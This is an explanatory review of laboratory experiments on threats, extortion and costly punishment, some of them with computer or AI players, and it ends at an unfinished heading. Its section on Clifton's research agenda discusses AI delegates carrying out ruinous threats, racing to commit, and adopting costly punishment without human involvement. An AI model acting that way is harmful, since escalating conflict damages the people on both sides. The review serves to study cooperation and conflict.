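# Behavioural game theory experiments between people and AI: threats and costly punishment

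## What are these experiments, and why run them with AI?

Behavioural game theory is the study of how people actually play games of conflict and cooperation, usually through experiments with money at stake. Much of it concerns threats and punishment. A threat is a message or commitment to harm another player unless that player does, or avoids doing, something. Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower another player's. Most of the experiments pair people with each other, but a smaller number include an AI agent as a player, or something that the experimenter describes as one.

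In an early experiment with a computer, Sanfey et al. (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, put 19 volunteers in a brain scanner and had them split $10 with a series of partners. In some rounds the screen showed a picture of a computer for six seconds, then the computer's proposal for six more, such as $9 for the computer and $1 for the volunteer. The volunteer pressed one button to accept the split, which gave each side its share, or another to reject it, which left both with nothing.

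A volunteer who rejects a mean offer from a person has fairly clearly paid a dollar to take nine from whoever made it. A computer has no use for nine dollars, so there must be another explanation when a volunteer rejects its offer. The volunteer may dislike the split whoever proposed it, may want to punish the programmer or the experimenter, or may be acting from a habit formed with people.

The volunteers rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they believed a person had made them, although the computer's offers were identical. This suggests that the urge to reject depends partly on believing that the offer came from a person. But the sample was small, and another experiment found almost no difference. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, where a passive third player also received a share, responders accepted 53% of the computer's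 offers on average and 52% of the human ones. When an offer was unfair to both the responder and the third player, the median acceptance rate was 2% for computer offers and zero for human ones, so people will sometimes give up money to reject a computer's offer.

Whether rejecting an offer punishes anyone also depends on where the computer's money goes. In *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, the researchers told participants that the computer's winnings would return to the laboratory's general funds. The laboratory then gets the computer's share back if the participant accepts, and presumably keeps the whole sum if the participant rejects. If so, a rejection costs the participant money without punishing anyone.

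### Why a money-maximiser never carries out a costly threat

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article defines a game as a situation in which at least one agent can do the best for herself only by anticipating how others will respond. A payoff is a number that represents how highly a player ranks an outcome. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every point at which a player might have to move. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by changing her strategy while the others kept theirs.

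The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria. In one, the responder plans to reject anything below $5 and the proposer offers exactly $5. Neither has a reason to change strategy, because the proposer would get nothing if he offered less, and the responder can't gain from a different plan when the offer is already $5. But this equilibrium depends on the responder's plan to turn down an offer of, say, $4, and a player who cares only about money would accept it.

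Subgame perfection rules out such plans. A subgame is the part of a game that follows from a single decision point, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In games like these, we find such an equilibrium by backward induction, solving the last decision first. If the proposer offers $1, the responder chooses between $1 and nothing, so she accepts. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest sum he can.

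The same reasoning applies to threats in general. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game with three moves. A threatener makes a threat or stays quiet; the target gives in or refuses; after a refusal, the threatener carries out the threat or lets it drop. In one of Clifton's examples, giving in costs the target 5 and earns the threatener 5, while a threat that the threatener carries out costs the target 10 and the threatener 2. Assume that a threat which the threatener drops leaves both at zero. Then, working backwards:

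- After a refusal, the threatener compares −2 with 0 and lets the threat drop.
- The target, knowing this, compares −5 for giving in with 0 for refusing, and refuses.
- The threatener, knowing that, has nothing to gain from threatening in the first place.

Whatever the exact numbers, a player who cares only about maximising money will not carry out a threat if doing so costs something and there is no later round in which it could pay off. A target who understands this will ignore the threat.

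A commitment device, anything that binds a player in advance to a stated action, changes the result. If the threatener can visibly remove the option of backing down, the target must choose between −5 and −10, and gives in. The threat is now credible, meaning that the target has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. Repetition can also make threats credible, because a player who keeps carrying them out gains a reputation for doing so.

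Real people carry out costly threats even without a commitment device or a reputation to protect. Clifton points out that rejecting an unfair split is equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot game. Proposers seem to understand, without the responder having to say so, that if they don't offer a decent share, both players will get nothing. Sanfey et al. report that the most common offer in industrialised societies is around half of the sum, and that responders reject offers of about 20% roughly half the time.

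These rejections do not show that people are irrational. Economists who follow Paul Samuelson use "utility" for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. In that sense, a responder who would willingly give up a dollar to upset a stingy proposer is maximising utility when she rejects the offer. The rejections do refute the narrower assumption that she cares only about money. When the proposer is a machine, it is harder to see what else she might be giving up the money for.

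### Two more basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two money-maximisers end up with 2 each when they could have had 3.

Experimenters often have the same pair play repeatedly, so a player can answer a defection by defecting in the next round. If both know which round is the last, backward induction makes this threat ineffective, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so defecting in the round before puts no future cooperation at risk, and so on back to the first round. If the end is uncertain and the players care enough about future rounds, the prospect of retaliation can sustain cooperation even under subgame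 perfection. But retaliation may then increase the punisher's later earnings, which makes it hard for researchers to tell a taste for punishing from a plan to earn more.

In a public goods game, the members of a group decide how much to put in a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. With *n* players and a multiplier *m*, each player's payoff is

endowment − own contribution + (*m*/*n*) × total contributions.

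In a common version, four players start with 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, so *m*/*n* is 0.4. Each token put in the pool returns 0.4 to every player, 1.6 in total, but leaves its contributor 0.6 worse off. Players end the round with 32 tokens each if everyone contributes everything, and 20 each if no one contributes. A free-rider among three full contributors ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens, while the other three get 24 each.

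A money-maximiser therefore contributes nothing. People start by contributing around half of their endowment and gradually contribute less over the rounds, but don't reach zero, according to the summary of human results in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

Many versions add a second stage in which players see one another's contributions and can pay to punish. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), where language models play the game, uses a typical rule in which each token a player spends on punishment takes three from the target. Among people, contributions tend to rise when this stage is added, although by backward induction it should make no difference. Nobody should punish in the last of a known number of rounds, since punishing costs tokens and nothing follows, and the same then holds for every earlier round.

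### What makes an experiment behavioural

Game theory studies what ideally rational players would do. In an encyclopedia entry, Eric van Damme describes behavioural game theory as looking for better answers to the question "how do humans play?" Three features of the usual laboratory method matter for threats and punishment.

These experiments use real money, so a participant who rejects an offer of $1 loses a dollar. In a questionnaire, rejecting the offer costs nothing, and people may do it just to look principled.

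Anonymity keeps reputation and fear of revenge from affecting players' choices. The ultimatum scenario in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses the standard condition that neither participant will ever learn who the other is. Sanfey et al. were less strict, since their volunteers met the ten supposed partners beforehand and saw a name and photograph in each round. But the volunteers played each partner only once, and the experimenters told them that no partner would learn how they had treated the others, so rejecting an offer could not lead to better offers later.

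Controlled treatments let an experimenter identify causes. One group plays one version of a game, another group plays a version that differs in a single respect, and the difference in behaviour is the effect of that change. A game has many features that can be varied. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) covers group sizes from 2 to 20, games of 1 to 30 rounds and returns per contribution from 0.06 to 0.7. It also varies whether players can chat, whether they know when the game will end, whether they learn who punished whom, and how much a unit of punishment costs. A result from one combination of settings may not hold under another.

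Adding a machine to the game gives the experimenter another variable, though a tricky one. The experimenter can keep the offers fixed and change only what the volunteer believes about their origin. Sanfey et al. did roughly this. Their "human" offers followed a predetermined script so that every volunteer saw the same set.

### Where the programme came from

Researchers had used computer opponents for years, often as a control condition in studies of how people treat each other. Jesse Clifton argued for studying how people interact with machines for its own sake in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict involving advanced AI. A version appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in December 2019, and the centre published the agenda in January 2020. Most of it concerns failures of cooperation between "transformative"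 AI systems, those that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Section 6.1 covers behavioural game theory.

Clifton argues that human quirks could matter in a conflict between powerful AI systems because people may well remain part of those systems. An AI might pursue whatever a human overseer approves of, imitate a human demonstrator, or infer its goals from what people do. The system might also be a person with very good AI tools. In all these cases, human responses help determine whether an opportunity for cooperation or conflict turns out well, and Clifton did not expect human overseers to bargain as theory recommends. An overseer who would reject a $1 offer out of anger might also have an AI delegate carry out a ruinous threat. Clifton also raises the possibility that AI systems that learn alongside other agents could pick up humanlike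 habits, such as costly punishment, and act on them with no person involved at the moment of decision.

This argument is a reason to run experiments, but it came with questions and no data. The central question is when people become convinced that an artificial agent will do what it has committed to do, and how they behave once they are or are not convinced. Theory doesn't settle whether being a machine makes an agent's threats more or less credible. People should expect a machine to back down if they think it only maximises money, but to follow through if they think it is a program with a fixed rule. Clifton notes that AI systems might build commitment devices that no person could, but that they lack the signals, such as visible anger, that evolution gave people for making threats believable.

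A related question is how quickly players use commitment devices when they get repeated chances to bind themselves, and how the other players react. The worry is that players will race to commit first. Clifton models this race as the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. In Clifton's payoffs, a lone committer gains 1 at the other's expense, both get 0 if neither commits, and both lose 10 if both do. In the equilibrium where the players randomise, each commits with probability 1/10. Both therefore commit one time in a hundred, and each player's average payoff is −0.1, which is worse than the 0 they would get if neither committed.

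Clifton sketches a safer alternative, which is to commit to carrying out the threat only if the other side refuses a stated split. This is fragile because two players with different ideas of the right split will still end up in conflict. Experiments could test whether people would choose it. The closest evidence in the agenda is a 2017 experiment by Quek, in which human subjects went to war much more often when commitments could not be enforced.

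Another limitation is that the typical experiment has only about ten dollars at stake, while the agenda concerns catastrophes. Sanfey et al. report that offers are near-equal whatever the sum, which is mildly reassuring, but laboratory sums cover a narrow range. Clifton observes that sensitivity to stakes varies by type of decision, so it would have to be measured specifically for threats.

Beliefs about how machines reason matter too. People tend to assume that others think fewer steps ahead than they do. The standard illustration is a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who expects the others to guess at random, averaging around 50, picks 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning forever leads to zero. Teo reports that people's first guesses cluster near 37, so most take only about one step. Clifton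 suggests that people may stop assuming they think further ahead than their opponent when they face a computer they believe to be highly intelligent. In a threat game, they might then assume that the machine has a reason for its threat that they cannot see.

Attitudes may also change as people get used to intelligent machines, which would make evidence collected now out of date. In the bargaining experiment reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human proposers who faced one opponent of each label offered an average of 3.333 points to the one labelled human and 2.386 to the one labelled AI. Across all the proposers in mixed groups, the gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. But ten rounds are too few to show how attitudes might change over years, and making a smaller offer is much milder than issuing or defying a threat.

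The centre has since revised its research plans, with an update on multi-agent work in March 2021 and a measurement agenda in June 2024, so Clifton's list is best read as a record of the questions that seemed worth asking in 2020. It ends with a request to extend existing experiments, especially those on damaging failures such as threats, to interactions between humans and AIs. The two studies it cites as examples are both laboratory experiments on extortion in which all the players were people.

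## How do threats work between people in the laboratory?

A threat can have four parts: a demand, a message about what will follow a refusal, the target's response and, if she refuses, carrying out the threat. Most experiments let players decide only some of these parts. In the extortion game, players choose what to demand, and the threat comes from their known power to punish. In the deterrence game, the rules set the demand, and players write their own messages.

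In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) used a game much like Clifton's to discuss how a threatener can make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt him. The threatener can commit himself to it irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational.

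A threat can work even when punishment is not certain. Andrighetto, Grieco and Conte (2015), in *Fairness and Compliance in the Extortion Game*, summarise Ellsberg's idea of "critical risk", the probability of punishment above which the target prefers to give in. In Clifton's example, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if she is punished, so her critical risk is 50%.

### Demands and payments in the extortion game

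Clifton cites two extortion experiments. The earlier one, *Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011), had pairs of people play 15 rounds. In each round, one player demanded a cash transfer, the other paid or refused, and after a refusal the first player could punish the second. If both players care only about money, backward induction predicts that nobody punishes and so nobody pays.

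In the experiment, most targets paid, and very few refused every demand. The demanders punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, so a failure to understand what punishment cost them is unlikely to explain it. Bolle and colleagues found the behaviour compatible with "linear spite", a steady taste for lowering the other player's payoff. The threat of punishment worked, but actual punishment didn't make targets more obedient, and they either ignored it or reacted badly to it.

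Andrighetto and colleagues ran a more elaborate game with 171 students in Rome in 2013. Each group of three stayed together for ten periods. One member was the potential extorter and two were potential targets, though the instructions called them only A and B. Each period went as follows:

- The targets answered three general-knowledge questions, with 25 seconds for each. A correct answer earned 40 tokens, and each second left over earned one more.
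- The extorter saw what each target had earned and requested any amount of it, from nothing to everything.
- Each target handed over as much of the request as she chose.
- The extorter could then remove one, two or three questions from a target's next period, at a price of 10, 20 or 30 tokens.

Targets earned roughly 30 tokens per question, so an extorter paid 10 tokens to destroy about 30, close to the three-to-one rate typical of public goods games. But punishment also left the extorter less to take in the next period, because the target had fewer questions. Nobody could punish in the tenth period because there was no next period to shorten.

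Selfish players are again predicted neither to punish nor to pay. The four treatments varied who became an extorter, whether extorters also earned money from the quiz, and whether each target learned how much the other target had paid in the previous period.

| Treatment | Extorter's role | Extorter earns from quiz | Targets see each other's payments | Request, % of target's earnings | Payment, % of request |
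|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random | Yes | No | 35.6 | 28.6 |
| Role choice | By stated preference | Yes | No | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| Unequal income | By stated preference | No | No | 45.7 | 33.1 |
| Feedback | By stated preference | No | Yes | 48.0 | 32.9 |

*Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* (Andrighetto and Grieco, 2020) is a later, fuller analysis of the same sessions, so the two papers count as one experiment.

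Extorters asked for between a third and a half of what the target had earned, and for more when they had no other income. This was close to what they considered fair, which averaged 38% in a questionnaire afterwards, compared with 28% among targets. Extorters tended to treat their two targets alike. Those who had asked for the role requested slightly less than those who got it at random, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.065).

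Targets paid about a third of the request in every treatment. In the baseline, a target with 89 tokens was asked for about 32 and paid about 10. Fear of punishment explains only part of this, because targets still paid 17.5% of the request, roughly half the usual share, in the tenth period, when extorters could not punish. Some may have thought a small transfer was fair, and others may have paid out of habit.

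Targets also copied each other. In the feedback treatment, those who learned that the other target had paid at least 30% of the request paid 47%, while those who learned of a smaller payment paid 23%. The 2015 paper uses a 50% cutoff for the same data and reports 56% and 27%. The gap between what the two targets in a group paid averaged 42 percentage points in the first period and about 8 in most later ones.

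Feedback made targets act more alike but did not raise the average payment. A defiant neighbour reduced payments about as much as a compliant one increased them. Some of the similarity may also come from sharing an extorter. Andrighetto and Grieco conclude that conformity, not punishment, triggers compliance in this treatment, but the regression in which punishment has no detectable effect covers only 120 observations from 15 targets.

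Both papers describe punishment as rare, at under 30% of cases. However, the counts in the 2020 paper add up to 388 punishments in 1,137 cases, which is 34%, or about 38% without the tenth period. When extorters did punish, they usually removed only one question.

Across all treatments, targets paid more after a punishment. Targets who were not punished reduced the share they paid by about 5 percentage points from one period to the next, and each question the extorter removed as punishment offset this by about 6 points. These figures may overstate the effect of punishment, because extorters tended to punish people who had just paid little, and someone who pays unusually little in one period is likely to pay more in the next even without being punished.

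### Why the two extortion experiments differ

In the 2011 game, as Bolle and colleagues describe it, the target either pays the whole demand or refuses, while Andrighetto and colleagues let the target in their Roman game pay part of it. Someone willing to give up a third to keep the peace could therefore do so only in the Roman game. For this reason, the share of targets who paid in 2011 (most of them) and the amount targets paid in the Roman game (a third) measure different things.

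The source of the money may matter too. Players in the 2011 game received lump sums, while targets in the Rome experiment had just earned their tokens in a quiz and may have felt more entitled to keep them. Punishment in Rome also took effect after a delay and reduced what the extorter could collect later, so targets had more reason to doubt that the extorter would punish them. Because the designs differ in all these respects, comparing them can't show which difference made people pay less.

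The results also conflict on how punishment changes with experience. Bolle and colleagues saw it grow, whereas Andrighetto and Grieco report that it declined. But most of that decline comes from the tenth period, when punishment was impossible. Without that period, the estimated trend shrinks from −0.045 to −0.010 questions per period, too small to distinguish from zero.

Andrighetto and Grieco also say that their finding on the effectiveness of punishment confirms the earlier extortion results. This holds for the threat of punishment, but Bolle and colleagues found that targets who were punished did not become more compliant. Experiments on whether punishment works therefore have to separate its effect on people who fear it from its effect on people who have just experienced it.

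### How anger can make a threat credible

The extorters in Rome could demand a sum but could not write what would happen if they didn't get it. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) studied written threats using a deterrence game. In one version, the first mover can share, which gives the first mover $7 and the second mover $13, or grab. After a grab, the second mover can accept, which gives the first mover $17 and the second mover $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

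If both players care only about money, she accepts $3 and he therefore grabs. A message beforehand changes nothing, because it doesn't alter what she gains by accepting. Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that a message can matter if people get angry, since anger depends on what they expected. They use a model in which a player is frustrated when the best she can still get is less than she expected to get:

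frustration = expected payoff − highest payoff still available, or zero if this is negative

Frustration makes the other player's earnings unpleasant to her:

utility = own payoff − θ × frustration × other player's payoff

The number θ (theta) measures how sensitive she is to anger. At zero, she cares only about money. In the version with payoffs of (7, 13), (17, 3) and (0, 0), the calculation runs as follows:

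- Suppose she was sure he would share, so she expected $13. After a grab the most she can get is $3, and her frustration is 10.
- Accepting gives her a utility of 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ. Punishing gives her 0, because neither player gets any money.
- She punishes if 3 − 170θ is below zero, that is, if θ exceeds 3/170, about 0.018.
- Suppose instead that she expected him to grab and planned to accept. She expected only $3, so she is not frustrated, and she accepts whatever her θ.

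If her expectations fall between these extremes, so does the threshold. For example, if she thought he was equally likely to share or grab, and planned to accept a grab, she expected $8. Her frustration after a grab is then 5, and she punishes only if θ exceeds 3/85, about 0.035.

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), an unfinished later draft, describes how a threat can work by changing these expectations. She writes to him that she will punish a grab. If he believes her, and she believes that he does, she now expects him to share. If θ is high enough, a grab would then frustrate her enough to make her punish him, so his belief in the threat makes it credible.

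Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists. The second mover sends a threat and the first mover shares, but if she sent no threat, he would grab and she would accept. The proof doesn't guarantee that people will play this equilibrium. Even when θ is high, the game without messages has one equilibrium in which he shares because she would punish grabbing, and another in which he grabs because she would accept it. A threat may help the players settle on sharing.

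Threats can also make the target angry. A first mover who hoped for $17 and now sees $7 as the best he can get may prefer to grab and let both players end with nothing. By the same arithmetic, he does so if he expects punishment and his own θ exceeds 7/130, about 0.054. But Dufwenberg and colleagues show that this mutual destruction can't be an equilibrium when both players follow fixed plans, because if she foresees his defiance, the grab does not disappoint her and she accepts the $3.

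If the model is right, people may doubt a threat from a machine they think has no feelings, though these experiments did not test this.

### What happened when players could write threats

In the experiment reported in the 2019 draft, 294 participants at Virginia Tech played 20 rounds, changing partners but keeping the same role. In half the sessions, the second mover could send the first mover a message in her own words. The experimenters paid players for one randomly chosen round, plus a flat $5 for reporting what they planned to do and what they expected from the other player. The $5 was flat because, according to the 2025 draft, paying for accuracy could distort the answers.

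The experimenters used five sets of payoffs, each making punishment a dollar more expensive than the last. The table shows them for the basic game. The θ column gives the sensitivity above which a second mover would punish a grab after being certain that the first mover would share.

| If he shares (him, her) | If he grabs and she accepts (him, her) | θ needed to punish | Shared: no messages | Shared: messages | Punished a grab: no messages | Punished a grab: messages |
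|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9, $11 | $19, $1 | 0.005 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $8, $12 | $18, $2 | 0.011 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $7, $13 | $17, $3 | 0.018 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $6, $14 | $16, $4 | 0.025 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 0.033 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

Second movers punished less often as punishing became more expensive. The anger model predicts this, but so do most theories in which people will pay to punish. The effect of messages is more informative. First movers shared more often in all five versions when the second mover could write to them. Overall, sharing rose from 41% to 58%, figures that include a variant in which the first mover had to grab twice before the second mover could respond. This comparison is a fair test of communication because each session either allowed messages or did not.

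About 54% of the messages contained a threat to punish. In the basic game, first movers shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When they grabbed instead, second movers punished 43% of the time if they had threatened to and 18% if they had written something else. In the longer variant, where the second mover could write only after the first mover's first grab, the corresponding figures were 55% and 34% for sharing, and 43% and 23% for punishing.

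These differences don't prove that writing a threat makes people more willing to punish, because players chose what to write and some may have written threats because they already meant to punish. The overall rate of punishment after a grab was about 30% with or without messages, which fits that explanation. But messages may have deterred first movers from grabbing in the games where the second mover was most ready to punish, which would hide a real effect. Second movers stated their plans whether or not the first mover grabbed, so the plans avoid this problem. Communication raised the average planned probability of punishing by 5.6 percentage points.

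Players' reported expectations help explain why threats worked. Without messages, first movers in the basic game put the chance of punishment at 41% on average, close to the 38% that second movers planned. With messages, first movers' estimate rose to 60% while second movers' plans rose to 45%, so first movers overestimated the chance of punishment by much more. In the (7, 13) version, a first mover who cares only about money should share only if he thinks the chance of punishment is above 10/17, or 59%, which is his critical risk in Ellsberg's sense.

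In the longer variant, messages without threats made first movers less inclined to share and less worried about punishment. First movers seem to have expected a threat and taken its absence as a sign that the second mover would give in.

The evidence that anger is responsible is weaker than the evidence that threats deter. As the model predicts, second movers who had expected sharing were more likely to punish a grab, even after Dufwenberg and colleagues accounted for whether they had sent a threat. But the experimenters did not assign these expectations at random. Someone who dislikes going back on her word would also punish after a threat, even if she felt no frustration. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson used this preference for consistency, together with concern for fairness, to explain their own experiment on promises and threats.

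The anger model also affects how researchers should collect data. Under the strategy method, players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. A player who answers before any grab has not yet been frustrated, so her answer may not match what she would do in anger. Dufwenberg and colleagues therefore had second movers decide only after a real grab. They cite an experiment by Chiara Aina and colleagues in which people with high expectations punished as the model predicts when they responded to an actual move, but not under the strategy method.

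### How often people carry out their threats

Most of the threats that first movers defied in the Virginia experiment were bluffs. Across both forms of the game, second movers carried out 119 of 276 defied threats, or 43%. Carrying out a threat cost the second mover between $1 and $5 if the experimenters drew that round for payment, and it could not lead to a better deal from the same partner later.

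Earlier experiments reviewed in the 2019 draft by Dufwenberg and colleagues had mixed results. Rachel Croson and colleagues found that responders in ultimatum games who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were more likely to reject low ones. David Masclet and colleagues found that threats raised contributions in a public goods game, though less so with repetition. Ellingsen and Johannesson found less follow-through in an investment game, in which one player could exploit the other's investment. They recorded only nine threats. Five gave the threatener an occasion to act, and one did, but this sample is too small to set against the 276.

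In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) studied a more destructive threat. In their online experiment, pairs had 60 seconds to agree on how to split 100 tokens, and could communicate only by sending proposals. If they failed, each got a fallback payment that both knew in advance. These payments varied over 11 rounds, and players changed partners every round.

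In two of the three treatments, one player also had a "nuclear option". After a failed negotiation, she could replace the fallback payments with 0 for her opponent and 9 for herself. In one of these treatments, the option was always available. In the other, she had to activate it first, and a flashing red frame alerted her opponent if she did so during the negotiation. Activating it did not commit her to using it.

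About 85% of the players with a nuclear option never used it. Those who did tended to use it when it cost them little and hurt the opponent badly. After a failed negotiation, they were quite likely to use it if the fallback was 30 tokens for themselves and 60 for the opponent, which meant giving up 21 tokens to destroy the opponent's 60. They rarely used it when the fallbacks were reversed and they had to give up 51 tokens to destroy 30.

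Before playing, participants predicted how often people would use the option, and in most cases they guessed too high. They also expected more use when players had to activate it first, although this requirement made no difference overall. Opponents did not learn whether anyone had used the option against them until the experiment ended, so they could not correct their fears through experience. People also overestimated the danger in the deterrence game, even though first movers there saw the outcome after every round.

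The nuclear option did not generally help the players who held it, and it left their opponents worse off. Total payoffs were more than 3% lower when the option was always available than when neither player had it. Heinicke and colleagues also measured efficiency on a scale where 0% is the worse of agreement and the ordinary fallback, and 100% is the better. Efficiency fell from 84% to 57%.

Some of the loss came from players using the option, and the rest came from bad agreements. Fear of the nuclear option made agreements more common even when the players would have earned more in total without one. For example, if both fallbacks are 60, the players get 120 tokens in total by failing to agree and only 100 by agreeing. Activating the option did help in one situation, when the opponent was bargaining unusually hard, because it could make that opponent more willing to compromise.

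In the Virginia deterrence game, by contrast, messages raised the players' combined earnings by $1.05 per game. The players always divide $20 unless one of them punishes, so the whole gain came from less frequent punishment, which ended about 13% of games with messages and 18% without. The second movers who wrote the messages gained from them, while the first movers lost. A threat's effect on combined earnings thus depends partly on whether the outcome the threatener demands is itself wasteful.

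### Whether giving in settles the matter

A target may refuse a demand because she expects more demands if she gives in. The Roman extorters tended to ask more of targets who had paid a larger share in the previous period, so this expectation had some basis. To make giving in attractive, a threatener may need to commit to making no further demands, as well as to punishing refusal.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested a similar problem. Clifton's agenda cites this war experiment and dates it to 2017. Players took the roles of two countries bargaining over a prize worth 10 points. Under the rules in the paper's supplement, country A proposes a division, and country B accepts it or goes to war. If B accepts, A becomes stronger and confirms the division, and B can again accept or fight. If there is a war, each side loses 2 points. A war in the first stage splits the prize equally,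 so each country ends with 3 points. A war in the second stage leaves A with 5 and B with 1.

In one condition, A could not change its proposal after becoming stronger. A can ask for 7 and leave B with 3, the same as B would get by fighting, so the theory predicts peace. In the other condition, A could raise its demand after becoming stronger. It can then ask for 9, because B would get only 1 from a late war. B should foresee this and fight at once for 3 points, however generous A's first proposal looks. The two countries then get a total of 6 points instead of a possible 10.

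As predicted, conflict was much more common when A could change its demand. Quek also found that hiding each side's cost of war from the other made no significant difference while power was shifting. The players divided points worth 50 cents each and were instructed to act as national leaders, whereas the Roman experiment used the neutral labels "A" and "B". Quek suggests that the effect could be even larger in real crises, because people may be less trusting when lives are at risk.

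## When do people pay to punish one another, and what does it achieve?

A threat deters people only if they think the person making it may carry it out, so it matters how readily people pay to punish. Experimenters measure this in three standard ways. A responder can reject an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, members of a group can fine each other after a round of the public goods game, and an outsider can pay to punish someone who mistreated another person.

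| Form of punishment | Who punishes | Price to the punisher | Loss to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 | The responder | $2 | $8 |
| Fining after a public goods round | Another group member | 1 token | 3 tokens |
| Third-party punishment | An uninvolved observer | 1 point | 3 points |

In the ultimatum game, the proposer's offer sets the price of punishment. If the two players are dividing $10, rejecting an offer of $1 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, while rejecting $2 costs them $2 and $8. Lower offers are therefore cheaper to punish, which may partly explain why responders reject them more often. In the other two games, the experimenter sets the price, usually at one unit for every three taken from the target, and it stays the same however badly the target behaved.

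### Fines in public goods games

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter compared play with and without fines, both in groups that stayed together and in groups that changed every round. In their 2002 experiment, *Altruistic punishment in humans*, nobody met the same person twice, which removed most of the selfish reasons to punish. Groups of four played six rounds with fines and six without. Each player had 20 money units per round, and each unit spent on a fine took three from the person fined. Contributions fell over the rounds when players could not punish, and rose quickly towards the maximum when they could.

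A fine might turn a free-rider into a contributor, but only the free-rider's later groups would benefit, so Fehr and Gächter called the punishment altruistic. They attributed it, though, to negative emotions towards free-riders rather than a wish to help strangers. People also punish when a fine can't immediately change anyone's behaviour. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a later experiment in which the amount of punishment did not change significantly when others could not immediately observe it.

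Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player had the usual 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. In the rounds with punishment, players saw the contributions and could then assign up to 10 deduction points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, as usual. Players did not learn who had punished them.

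In Boston, players spent 2.74 tokens on average to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they did. If all three other members did this, a free-rider would lose about 25 tokens, more than the 12 gained by contributing nothing instead of 20.

### Punishing the people who contribute

Players also fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities, while in others players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Punishment of free-riders varied much less between cities. The table shows six of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

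| City | Mean contribution without fines (of 20) | Mean contribution with fines (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, counting weakly significant results, and made no significant difference in the other five. Across all 16, average contributions with fines were lower where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90). Earlier similar experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment increased cooperation, so researchers who worked only there had reason to think the effect was general.

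Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Free-riders who lost tokens could not see who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Players engaged in more antisocial punishment when they had received more punishment in the previous round. This pattern was clear in seven cities and weaker or absent in the rest.

Revenge can't fully explain why people punish contributors, because participants in the cities where this was later most common had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including resentment of people who make others look bad and a competitive wish to earn more than others. Since each token spent on a fine takes three from its target, a player who only wants to beat the others can gain on anyone by fining them.

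Students also punished contributors more in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. But these countries differ in many other ways, and 16 groups of students are too few to show what causes the difference in punishment.

### When targets can hit back

The students in these groups had to guess whom to take revenge on. People who know who punished them can retaliate more accurately, which makes punishing a free-rider riskier. The review *Punishment* reports that most studies in which punishment raised cooperation prevent such targeted retaliation, for example by changing the groups every round. These studies may overstate what punishment achieves between people who know each other. The review also reports that free-riders sometimes respond to light punishment but not to harsh punishment, and that a meta-analysis covering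 18 societies found signs of publication bias towards positive results.

Punishment can raise contributions, but its costs can outweigh its benefits, as *Winners don't punish*, by Dreber, Rand and colleagues, and other studies found. The threat experiments also limited retaliation. In the Roman extortion game and the Virginia deterrence game, a punished player could not punish in return.

### Punishment by outsiders

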